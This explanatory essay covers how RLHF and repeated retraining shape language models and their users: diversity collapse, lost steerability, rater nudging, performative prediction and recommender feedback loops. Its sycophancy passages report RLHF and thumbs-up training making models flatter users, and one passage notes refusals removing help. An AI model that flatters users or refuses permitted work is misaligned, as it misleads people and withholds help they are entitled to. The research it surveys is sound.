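In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much diversity was lost at each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 tasks from arithmetic to storytelling, and computed how much the answers differed in meaning. On average, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 distinct answers, and the finished models' 16 answers amounted to about 1.8.

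The Olmo recipe differs from classic RLHF. It starts with fine-tuning on examples, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same optimum as RLHF but fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The last stage is reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards and no KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions that went through these stages with different data and a third that skipped the first two stages.

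| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (trained on long reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (trained on broader data) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

All figures are percentages of the base model's variety. A loss of variety measured after preference training may have happened earlier. Think had already lost most of its variety before preference training with DPO, probably because its training examples came from just two other models. This left DPO little to remove. Instruct had kept more, and DPO removed almost a quarter of the original variety.

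Some of the drop in variety is welcome because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38 per cent of the drop remained on a set of programming problems and 83 per cent on a test of following formatting instructions. The trade-off between variety and quality is clearest in stories. The finished models' 16 stories amounted to about 2.6 distinct ones, down from 6.9, yet an AI judge preferred them to the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. The Think model's stories also used a more varied vocabulary than the base model's, so a reader who looked only at the wording might miss the narrowing.

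The clearest measurement of how RLHF in the strict sense affects variety is from 2024. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) recounts, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries, both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. The 2026 paper's own experiments used fine-tuning on examples, and they suggest that narrowing is not inevitable. Some models started out more varied than the human texts they were supposed to match and others less varied, and fine-tuning brought both groups closer to the target.

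### Whether the missing answers can be brought back

A language model that gives similar answers by default may still be able to give others. For example, it might write brief reminders unless someone asks for a formal one, and most people would be happy with that. Asking explicitly for a missing kind of answer tests whether the model can still give it.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on questions about everyday decisions, each offering two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained the models to favour one side, then described the other side and instructed the models to answer according to it. Before training, the models could follow either side. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction, even in areas of life that the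 training questions had left out. This happened with fine-tuning on examples, DPO and RLHF, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse in DPO and RLHF. When the models answered in their own words, their ability to follow the instruction lasted longer, but it also declined with enough training.

A model could fail this test because it no longer recognises which answer fits the requested view, or because it recognises the answer but gives the other one. To separate these causes, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given view. When a model failed to follow the instruction, it usually failed to recognise the answer too. They then took versions of Llama 3.1 whose scores had fallen almost to zero on both tests and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Both scores recovered to more than 90 per cent on new questions, while the models largely kept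 their trained default. Some of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. Even so, the models had not permanently lost the ability to give the requested view, and restoring it didn't require undoing the original training.

The experiments show a mechanism, but not how much steerability any particular chatbot has lost, because they use a deliberately one-sided signal while commercial training mixes many aims. Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to protect the default mix of perspectives. The developer sets a target mix and adds a penalty for straying from it. The optimum is then a weighted geometric average of the target and the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. For example, if RLHF alone would give a 99 to 1 split and the target is an even split, weighting the two equally gives about 91 to 9. Within each perspective, the model still favours the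 answers that RLHF would favour. Two early trials moved the mix towards its target, but someone still has to choose the target.

### What RLHF does to the user

Nobody trains the user's weights, so the same procedure has to be sorted again from the user's side.

RLHF affects users mostly by changing what the model shows them. When κ, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.2, an owner who asks for an invoice reminder gets the brief draft 99 times in 100. The penalty limits how much the model learns from raters, which keeps its responses closer to those of the reference model. A developer who lowers κ to make the model more responsive to raters therefore also narrows the range of responses users see.

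When training makes a model refuse a type of request, users lose the option of getting that help from it, although they may find it through a search engine or a competitor. Lambert reports that refusals have become less prominent as the industry has settled on a narrower set of harms, but also that a heavily trained model can be hard to change afterwards. A developer who wants to build on such a model without its refusals often does better to start from the base model. Users also lose options when a model becomes harder to steer, but this loss is less visible. A user who asks for the other side of an argument gets a fluent answer that still takes the default side, and may not notice that the request had no effect.

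RLHF may also attenuate users' updating if the model's agreement makes them more confident. Suppose somebody is 70 per cent sure of a claim and reads an article that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, their confidence should drop to 44 per cent. If a chatbot's agreement had already raised it to 90 per cent, the same article would lower it only to 75 per cent. Relative to its starting level, confidence falls by 38 per cent in the first case and 17 per cent in the second, so a test of updating would record attenuation. Both readers followed Bayes' rule and gave the article the same weight, but the second had earlier treated the chatbot's agreement as evidence when it would have agreed with anything.

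RLHF may also make models agree too readily, since comparisons can reward agreement if raters like supportive answers. Lambert gives OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example of extreme sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) note that some sycophantic behaviours strengthen after RLHF, but that most of the evidence is observational and often leaves unclear whether the reward model, the optimisation or both are responsible. The arithmetic above assumes that agreement changes people's confidence, so experiments on people are needed to measure how much it does.

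### Raters learn too

RLHF also depends on what raters learn. Developers give them instructions, examples and an interface, all of which influence the comparisons used to train the reward model.

An RLHF algorithm relies on an assumed rule for how people choose. When people choose differently, the algorithm infers their values incorrectly. Researchers usually respond by improving the rule, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose in the way the rule assumes.

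Their raters watched pairs of short clips from a simple game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. One possible rule is to choose the clip with the higher score so far. Another is to choose the clip with the better decisions, judged by the best final score still within reach. The rules can favour different clips when, for instance, one vehicle goes off course to collect coins while the other heads straight for the destination. The researchers randomly assigned raters to a control group or to a group nudged towards one of the rules. The table gives the percentage of choices that fitted the rule, in the control group and then in the nudged group.

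| Intervention | People per group | Score so far | Better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's value under the rule | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Train people to apply the rule | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Train them, then switch to a different game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Training worked for both rules in the original game but carried over to the new game only for the simpler one. People who had learned the other rule found it harder to concentrate, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect they were tired. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices by about ten points, but a question about better decision-making had no clear effect. The groups after the first row are very small. The significance tests also treat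 each person's roughly 50 choices as separate observations, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results.

The researchers wanted to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. In most conditions, a reward function learned from the nudged choices led to near-optimal play more often. However, people trained on the score-so-far rule didn't always agree with it. On a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), they rated how often they agreed at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained on the other rule. If a developer treats such comparisons as a record of what people like, that record will partly reflect the developer's own assumption about how people choose.

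The on-screen values and the lessons change the rater's inputs. None of the interventions removes any of the rater's options, since raters still broke the rule in about a quarter of choices. All of them change the reward model's inputs, because it receives the same clips with different labels.

These experiments used a game with many moves, so their results don't transfer directly to chatbots. Raters usually compare single answers when training language models, and in that case the two rules largely coincide. But related evidence suggests that raters adapt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people often answered differently when they knew their answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

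### One technique, two classifications

Like RLHF, some other techniques look different depending on whether one considers the model or its users. In the table, "system prompt" means the developer's standing instructions, "memory" means the details that some chatbots store about a user, and "personalisation" means any method of adapting answers to a particular user.

| Technique | For the model | For the user |
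|---|---|---|
| RLHF | The KL penalty attenuates updating; prompts and raters alter inputs; near-zero probabilities remove options in effect | Alters which answers arrive; may attenuate updating if agreement raises confidence |
| Refusals | Remove an option in effect, because complying becomes very unlikely | Remove the option of getting that help from this model |
| System prompt | Alters inputs | Alters which answers arrive; removes an option if it rules out a topic |
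| Memory | Alters inputs | Alters which answers arrive, in line with what the user said before |
| Personalisation | Alters inputs if it works through the context; trains the model further if it changes weights | Alters inputs, differently for each user |
| Frozen weights | Attenuate updating to zero between versions, but leave responses to the context intact | No direct intervention; the user keeps adapting to a model that stays the same |

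Personalisation that changes a model's weights does not fit any one of the three kinds alone, because it both gives the model more to learn from and lets it learn. Freezing the weights is the clearest case of an intervention on only one learner, because it stops the model from drifting towards its users, who can still drift towards it.

The rows also interact. An instruction in the system prompt to give balanced answers changes the model's inputs, but it works only if the model can still follow it. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, an instruction in the context often had no effect after one-sided training.

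### Plasticity and empowerment

The table treats the model and the user separately, but they exchange messages, so the model's influence on the user is also the user's susceptibility to the model, and vice versa. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this for an agent, which sends actions, and an environment, which sends back observations. The paper defines the agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions, and its empowerment as how much its actions influence its observations.

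They measure plasticity and empowerment in bits of information. For each action, they calculate how much the observations so far reduce the uncertainty of an onlooker who already knows the earlier actions. The sum over all actions is the agent's plasticity in that environment. Empowerment is defined the same way, with actions and observations swapped.

Suppose a user tosses a fair coin before each request to decide whether to ask for a formal or a brief reminder. If the model always complies, its plasticity is 1 bit per request. If it complies 89 per cent of the time, whichever type the user requests, its plasticity is about half a bit. If it always writes a brief reminder, its plasticity is zero. When we treat the user as the agent and the model as the user's environment, the user's empowerment equals the model's plasticity in each case.

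In general, an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The proof relies only on the definitions, which treat both agent and environment as rules that turn the history of their exchange into the next message. Swapping the labels "agent" and "environment" therefore turns plasticity into empowerment and vice versa.

For a model and its user, the result shows that a developer who makes the model less responsive to users' requests reduces those users' influence over it by the same amount. Users would therefore lose influence over the models that became less steerable in Dierking and colleagues' experiments. The more a model affects what its users type next, the more plastic those users are, by definition.

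A model and its user can both influence each other more at the same time, or both less. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity and its empowerment over the same stretch of interaction can't add up to more than a ceiling, which depends on the length of the stretch and the number of possible messages. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can only observe. The lever fully controls the light in the room at the other end, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. But a conversation allows an enormous number of possible messages and will seldom come near the ceiling, so one side can usually gain influence without the other losing any.

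The measure also covers only behaviour. A model with frozen weights still has plasticity because its answers depend on what the user types. A user who copies the model's draft word for word counts as highly plastic even if their opinions haven't changed. Abel and colleagues note that one could instead measure the influence on an agent's internal state, which would be closer to what α describes.

The measure also assigns a plasticity of zero to any agent in a completely predictable environment. If a user always sends the same message, that message carries no information, so the model's plasticity is zero even if it would have answered a different message differently. The measure also counts bits of information regardless of their subject, so it gives a choice between two fonts the same weight as a choice between two medicines.

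### Does everything depend on where the learner ends?

Because agent and environment are symmetric, one could object to sorting interventions into three kinds. If the two are interchangeable, someone could turn any intervention into another kind by changing what counts as part of the learner.

Whether a chatbot's stored note about a user counts as an input or as something learned depends on how the learner is defined. If the learner is the model's weights, the note is an input, but if it is the whole product, including the memory store, the note is part of what the learner has learned. Switching memory off therefore changes the inputs to the weights, but reduces how much the product updates. The boundary around a person can also be unclear. If a user keeps all their templates in a chatbot's memory and never writes a reminder without it, it is not obvious where the user's habits stop and the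 product's begin.

The objection is right that a class has no meaning until the learner is specified, which is why the table has two columns. A fuller table would add a third for raters and perhaps a fourth for the product as a whole. But even when the learner is specified as the model's weights, raising κ and recruiting different raters remain different interventions. Raising κ shrinks every shift in the log odds by the same factor, while new raters may reverse some shifts and leave others unchanged. The two produce the same model only in special cases, such as when raters become uniformly more indifferent.

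Some facts do not depend on where the boundary is drawn. Deleting a stored note undoes its effect in the next conversation, whether the note is called an input or a state. This requires no retraining, and the user can often do it without the developer's help. A default that came from RLHF is stored in the weights, so only someone with access to them can change it, though a user can override it for one conversation if the model is still steerable. It is therefore sensible for someone who wants to intervene to draw the boundary so that whatever they can change is outside it.

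## When repeated retraining settles and when it runs away

The raters' comparisons stay fixed during a single round of RLHF, but when a model is repeatedly retrained on users' behaviour, each deployed version changes the distribution of the data used to train the next. Researchers call this performative prediction. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologise" performs an apology instead of describing one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

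Acting on a prediction can make it true or false. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which discharged patients will soon be readmitted. Staff follow up the patients at high risk, and some of them stay well as a result, which makes the prediction wrong. The other predicts which patients will die. If doctors respond to a bad prognosis by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient dies as predicted.

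### Stable and optimal models

Suppose an app forecasts the probability θ that a viewer will finish a video, and displays the video more prominently when the forecast is high. Prominence attracts committed viewers, so the true probability of finishing is 0.2 + 0.6θ. Each retraining sets the new forecast to the share of viewers who finished under the old one. Starting from 0, the forecast moves to 0.2, 0.32, 0.39 and 0.44, and approaches 0.5. At 0.5, half the viewers finish, so retraining leaves the forecast unchanged.

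A model that retraining leaves unchanged is *performatively stable*. It has the lowest error of any model on the data that it causes itself. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error when we test every model on the data which that particular model would cause. Write D(θ) for the distribution of data after the developer deploys model θ, and loss(z; θ) for the model's error on a data point z. Then:

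- θ is stable if no other θ′ has a lower average loss(z; θ′) over data from D(θ).
- θ is optimal if no other θ′ has a lower average loss(z; θ′) over data from D(θ′).

In the video example, if a finished video counts as 1 and an unfinished one as 0, and error is the squared difference from the forecast θ, the average error is 0.2 + 0.2θ − 0.2θ². This is 0.25 at the stable forecast of 0.5 and 0.20 at a forecast of 0 or 1. Retraining has therefore settled on the forecast with the highest average error. Only half of viewers finish when the forecast is 0.5, which makes the outcome as hard to predict as possible. When the forecast is 1, 80 per cent finish, so the average error is lower even though the forecast is too high.

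*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a stable model can have the highest possible error even when retraining reliably converges to it, and that the gap to the optimum can be arbitrarily large. The paper compares a stable model to somebody in an echo chamber, whose ideas are confirmed whenever they voice them. In Nguyen's terms it is closer to an epistemic bubble, because the model would respond normally to other data but never receives any. The app's developer sees that the forecast and the finishing rate are both 50 per cent, and has no reason to suspect a problem. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check whether a model is stable using only that model and its own data, but would have to know how people would react to every alternative to check whether it is optimal.

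"Optimal" here means only that the predictions are accurate. The app predicts best if it either hides the video or promotes it as much as possible, and neither is obviously good for viewers. A model that predicts death looks more accurate whenever its prognosis leads doctors to stop treating a patient who would otherwise have lived.

The two kinds of model are sometimes the same. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that retraining finds the optimum in a simple regression problem if deployment changes only the average outcome, but misses it if deployment also changes how widely outcomes vary. Deploying the video forecast changes both, because a yes-or-no outcome varies most when the odds are even.

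### The 2020 convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough. Their condition uses three numbers:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the model's parameters move by a distance d, the distribution of the data moves by at most εd.
- μ is the curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values.
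- L is the smoothness of the loss. If a data point moves by a distance d, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most Ld.

Retraining converges if

ε < μ/L.

To see why, suppose the current model is a distance d from the stable one. Its data then differ from the stable model's data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most Lεd. This moves the best parameters by at most Lεd/μ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/μ. If that factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero. In the video example, μ and L are both 2 and ε is 0.6, so the distance to 0.5 shrinks by 40 per cent with each retraining.

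Miller and colleagues found a second threshold at half this value. If ε is at most μ/(2L), and the data respond to the model in a sufficiently regular way, a model's error on the data that result from deploying it has a single minimum. A developer can then find the best model by testing small changes and keeping those that reduce the error. Between the two thresholds, retraining still converges but may end at the worst model, as it did with the video. If the reaction were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the stable forecast would be 0.33, with an error of 0.222. The best forecast would be 0, with an error of 0.20, so retraining would still miss it, but by less.

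The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, assume that a share ρ of the data comes from a source that the model does not influence. The condition then loosens to

ε < μ/((1 − ρ)L),

where ρ is the smallest such share in any round. If at least half the data always comes from outside, retraining can cope with reactions twice as strong. This explains why the archive in the earlier example of warm and plain drafts had to supply a third of the data. Near an even split, each retraining multiplied a style's lead by 1.5, and replacing a third of the data reduces that factor to 1.

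Outside data stabilises retraining only if it stays fairly steady. When it changes, the model that retraining would settle on changes too, and the current model lags behind. If the stable value moves by 0.1 each round and retraining closes 30 per cent of the gap, the model ends up about 0.33 behind. If retraining closes only 10 per cent of the gap, because people react more strongly to the model, it ends up 1.0 behind. Lee and Zrnic conclude that retraining on the latest data works well when outside changes are slow, and poorly when they are fast and unpredictable.

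### The stable signal

The 2020 condition offers no guarantee when people react strongly, as they often do to a ranking or a recommendation. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, approaches the problem by splitting each outcome into two parts. The stable signal is the part that does not depend on the deployed model, such as a video's quality. The rest is the model's own influence. If the deployed model makes the prediction f for an item, the average outcome is

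α × stable signal + β × f.

Here α is the strength of the signal (earlier it was the update rate), and β is the strength of performativity. Predictions tend to be self-fulfilling when β is positive and self-defeating when it is negative.

The developer now trains a new model on these outcomes by minimising its squared error plus a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction. Penalties of this sort are a form of *regularisation*, which developers normally use to stop a model from fitting accidents in its training data. For an item with average outcome m, the new prediction a minimises (a − m)² + δa², apart from a constant. The slope of this expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero when a = m/(1 + δ). The update rule is therefore

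next model = (α × stable signal + β × current model) / (1 + δ).

Setting the next model equal to the current one gives the fixed point, which is α/(1 + δ − β) times the stable signal. Each retraining multiplies the model's distance from this point by β/(1 + δ), so the model converges from any starting point exactly when β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The table shows this for α = 0.3, a model that starts at zero, and a stable signal of 1.

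| β | δ | After 1 retraining | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 | Settles at 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 1.09 | 2.23 | 7.79 | Grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.37 | Settles at 0.375 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.37 | 0.48 | −0.71 | Swings ever more widely |

The pattern in the last row is like drivers all avoiding a road that their navigation app shows as congested, then all returning when the next version shows it as clear. Self-defeating predictions can also run away if people overreact to them.

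### Why regularisation stops the runaway

The penalty makes the model respond less to new data. Without it, a rise of 1 in the average outcome raises the next prediction by 1. With δ = 1, the same rise raises the next prediction by only 0.5. People still react with a strength of 1.2, but only half of that reaction carries into the next prediction, so each round multiplies the model's earlier influence by 0.6.

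Slowing the model's updates without the penalty would only delay the runaway. Suppose the developer drops the penalty and moves each new version only a tenth of the way from the old prediction towards the latest outcomes. At β = 1.2, the model's earlier influence is then multiplied by 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.02 in every round, so it keeps growing. The penalty works because it pulls every version towards the same fixed point, zero. Slower updates do stop overreaction. At β = −1.2, moving halfway each time gives a factor of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the swings die out almost immediately.

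Regularisation distorts the size of the predictions. In the third row, the model settles on a prediction of 0.375, but the average outcome is 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.375 = 0.75. If the outcome were hours of watch time, the platform would permanently predict half the true figure. Hardt notes that regularisation preserves the relative sizes of the predictions for different items, and that a developer who can estimate β from successive models can correct the scale.

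A ranking depends only on the relative sizes of the scores. If two videos have quality 3 and 1 but the first model scores them 1 and 5, then with α = 0.3, β = 1.2 and δ = 1, four retrainings bring the scores to 1.11 and 0.97, putting the better video ahead. This happens because the effect of the first model's mistake shrinks with each retraining, while the difference in quality affects the new data every time. Without the penalty, the worse video stays ahead and its lead keeps growing.

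A platform that needs only a ranking can instead rescale the whole model to a fixed size after each retraining. Hardt proves that the model's direction then converges to the stable signal for any positive β, however large, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. If clicks depend 90 per cent on a video's position and 10 per cent on its quality, the error in direction (measured by the tangent of half the angle) shrinks by at least a tenth per round. Cutting the error to a tenth of its initial size could take up to 22 retrainings, which would last less than five days at Cursor's five-hour cycle, or 22 years with yearly retraining.

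The same update rule holds for some yes-or-no outcomes, such as clicks, if the signal and the model's influence are additive in the log odds. Hardt also applies the rule to mixtures of human-written and model-written text.

### When the ranking comes out wrong

So far, β has been the same for every item, but in practice a prominent position may help a short, funny clip more than a lecture. Suppose the lecture has a stable component of 0.3 and a β of 0.2, while the clip has 0.2 and 0.7. Without regularisation, the lecture settles at 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and the clip at 0.2/0.3 = 0.67, so retraining converges to the wrong order. Hardt acknowledges that when feedback varies between items, the stable point need not match the stable signal. A penalty above 0.7 restores the right order here, but the developer would need to know how β varies to choose it.

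A stable signal can be biased. It only has to be independent of the deployed model, and people's liking for flattery may meet that condition as well as a video's quality does. Suppose one answer has a usefulness of 1.0 and no flattery, while another has a usefulness of 0.7 but earns an extra 0.5 because users enjoy the compliment. Their stable signals are 1.0 and 1.2. If feedback is equally strong for both, retraining eventually ranks the flattering answer first, even if the first model ranked it last. A larger δ does not help, because it only makes the model converge more reliably on what users reward.

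*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly improving chat models in a live product, gives examples of such biases. Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so models trained to predict the click reproduced sycophancy. Users also often skipped the button after a clarifying question and clicked it after the final answer, which favoured long answers over questions. The share of positive ratings varied between tasks such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model could predict ratings well from the task rather than the quality of the answer. The developers concluded that they should not optimise for these signals directly and used them only as additional scores when ranking candidate answers. The paper does not measure the size of these biases, but each comes from when and why people click, so there is little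 reason to expect retraining to remove it. Changing the inputs, for instance by ignoring ratings of goodbyes, is more promising.

The opposite problem arises if people have no fixed taste. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that in the standard setting, people react to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Users who learn will also carry over what earlier versions taught them. Suppose taste starts at 1 and the model at 2, with α = 0.3, β = 0.7 and no penalty, and taste moves a tenth of the way towards the model in every round. Both then settle at 1.25. With a fixed taste, the model would have returned to 1, but here a quarter of its original error remains permanently in both the model and the users' taste. The final data would not reveal this error, because the model and the users agree.

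### Greedy retraining

The update rule also assumes that every item keeps receiving some attention. Hardt allows the deployed model to change how often an item appears by any amount, but not to remove it. If a platform ranks a video so low that nobody watches it, the next model has no watch time from which to learn its quality, so the low rank can effectively remove the video from the model's later choices.

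In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (2026), Banihashem, Collina and colleagues study this sort of loop for models that people prompt. They assume that users adapt strategically to the AI, that prompts only partly reveal what users want, and that the developer retrains *greedily*, using whatever looks best on the data so far without trying alternatives to learn about them. They focus on the favourable case where the AI and its users have aligned incentives, so no one gains by manipulating anyone.

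They prove that the system may still settle on an outcome worse than the best equilibrium (a combination of behaviours in which neither side could do better by changing its own), because it never explored enough to find the better one. This happens with positive probability in every case of their model. They also prove that in some cases the system converges to an outcome strictly worse than the one it started from. These cases form a non-degenerate subset, so they do not depend on an unlikely coincidence of numbers.

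Retraining an invoice assistant could go wrong in the first way. An owner who wants a formal reminder types "write a reminder", gets a brief one, concludes that the assistant can't do better, and from then on asks it only for brief notes. The log now contains satisfied requests for brief notes and no formal reminders, so the next version becomes even better at brief notes. The owner and the assistant are both responding sensibly to what they have seen, like the learner who gave up on the risky option after one loss, but here each also reinforces the other's behavior.

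The first result doesn't imply that most deployed models are stuck, because a positive probability can be very small. But it does show that aligned incentives alone don't guarantee that a model will avoid getting stuck. To prevent this, a developer has to use some answers for exploration, for example by occasionally offering a formal draft to people who didn't ask for one. Some of those people will get a worse answer as a result.

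### Changing the world or learning from it

Developers have only a sample of the people their model will affect, and people in the sample may also react to its predictions. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on the extra error that a model trained on such a sample could make on the whole population. These limits grow with m/n, the share of the n people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions, so the more a model changes people, the less reliably its developer can learn from them.

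In the worst case, the sample and the population react to a model in opposite ways. A navigation company might test a new model on drivers in San Francisco who trust the app and behave as it predicts, then release it to drivers across the Bay Area who do the opposite. The model would look much better on the test data than it is. Repeated retraining on the sample can make this worse. The upper bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of retrainings if reactions are strong enough, and levels off if they are weak.

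Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with German employment records. Job centres can use a model to predict who will stay unemployed for long and offer those people training, which may help them find work. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3 per cent) had at least one changed entry in their records two weeks later. Treating these changes as reactions to a model's predictions, the researchers calculate with 95 per cent confidence that a retrained model's logistic loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.30. Of this bound, 0.01 comes from the limited size of the sample and 0.29 from the changed records.

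A forecaster who gives everyone a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 0.69, so a possible excess of 0.30 is large. But 0.30 is a worst-case limit, and the actual excess may be far smaller. The example doesn't measure any agency's error, because records of the predictions that job centres made are seldom available.

They advise keeping the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, because it has the tightest guarantee of the successive versions. This is unusual advice in a field built around retraining. The later samples still help to estimate how far the population will shift, because they show how many people react. The advice suits a world that changes mainly because of the model. If the world also changes for other reasons, as in Lee and Zrnic's setting, the first model will go out of date, and a developer has to find out how much of the change the model caused before deciding whether to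 keep it.

The policy that teaches the developer most is not always the right one to choose. In a simulation with a second group of 41,585 job seekers, Rodemann and colleagues varied the share who received training from 1 to 50 per cent and assumed that everyone who was trained found a job. The guarantee weakened as the share rose, but more people found work, and a job centre has good reason to accept less reliable predictions in exchange for that.

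## Two tested cases: recommendations and model-written text

Researchers have tested parts of retraining theory in two kinds of feedback loop. A recommender system learns from people's reactions to the items it selected for them, and a generative model may train on text or images that earlier models produced.

### How a feed hides what it never shows

Suppose a viewer would watch 60 per cent of the astronomy clips and 50 per cent of the cooking clips that a platform showed them. The platform doesn't know this, and its first feed has 90 cooking clips and 10 astronomy clips because similar viewers liked cooking. The viewer watches 45 of the cooking clips and 6 of the astronomy clips, so cooking makes up 88 per cent of their history. A model trained on this history as a record of taste will rate cooking far above astronomy, although the viewer slightly prefers astronomy. This distortion is called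 exposure bias.

If each new feed copies the proportions in the viewer's latest history, the error corrects itself slowly. Each round multiplies the ratio of astronomy to cooking clips by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the feed has equal shares of each after about 12 rounds. After another 12, astronomy fills 90 per cent of the feed, although the viewer likes cooking almost as much. But if the first feed has no astronomy clips, the ratio stays at zero.

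The platform can get the correct rates of 50 and 60 per cent by dividing the number of clips watched by the number shown. For a topic it has never shown, both numbers are zero, so it has to guess the rate. If the guess is too low, the topic stays out of the feed and the viewer has no chance to correct it. The learner who gave up on the risky option was in a similar position, but knew that the option existed.

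Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, proposes a way to check whether users can change what a recommender shows them. For a given item, an auditor calculates the highest probability of recommendation that a user could achieve by changing their own ratings. If that probability is near zero, the recommender has in effect removed the option. If the user could easily reach the item but never does, their own choices are a more likely explanation.

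### Degenerate loops

The viewer's taste stayed fixed in this example. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when recommendations change a user's taste. The paper uses "filter bubble" for a system's narrow selection of content, and "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a user's interest. Neither definition involves distrust of outsiders, which is central to Nguyen's account of echo chambers.

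In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the user clicks on the item with probability 1/(1 + exp(−μ)). Suppose a click raises μ by a small step and a missed click lowers it by the same step. At μ = 0, interest is equally likely to rise or fall. At μ = 1, the user clicks 73 per cent of the time, so interest rises by 0.46 steps on average each time the item is shown. At μ = −1, it falls by the same amount. Interest therefore tends to move away from zero, and it moves faster the further it has gone. Jiang and colleagues call the process degenerate if interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started.

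Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time. The system with exact information about how strongly showing each item would reinforce the user's interest in it degenerated fastest, followed by one with information about the user's current interests. Two systems that had to learn by trial and error were slower, and random recommendations were slowest. More accurate systems thus degenerated faster. Exploration is an unreliable remedy, because it can also reveal which items strengthen the user's interest most quickly. Jiang and colleagues instead suggest adding new items at a steady rate, so that the system can limit how often it shows any one of them.

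These results depend on how users are assumed to react to clicks. Nothing in the simulation makes users bored or draws them back to their original tastes. The simulation shows that an accurate recommender can push people to extremes if they react this way, but measuring whether they do requires real users.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random 10 per cent of users. The boost ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed, so it affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical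 user receives in a day.

Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users in each of the treated and control groups. During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75 per cent more late at night and 2.18 per cent more overall than the control group. Only 18.5 per cent of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. If this difference in reminders caused the whole effect, late-night use rose by about 93 per cent among people who saw a reminder only because of the boost.

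The effect outlasted the campaign. Overall use remained roughly 0.8 to 1 per cent higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

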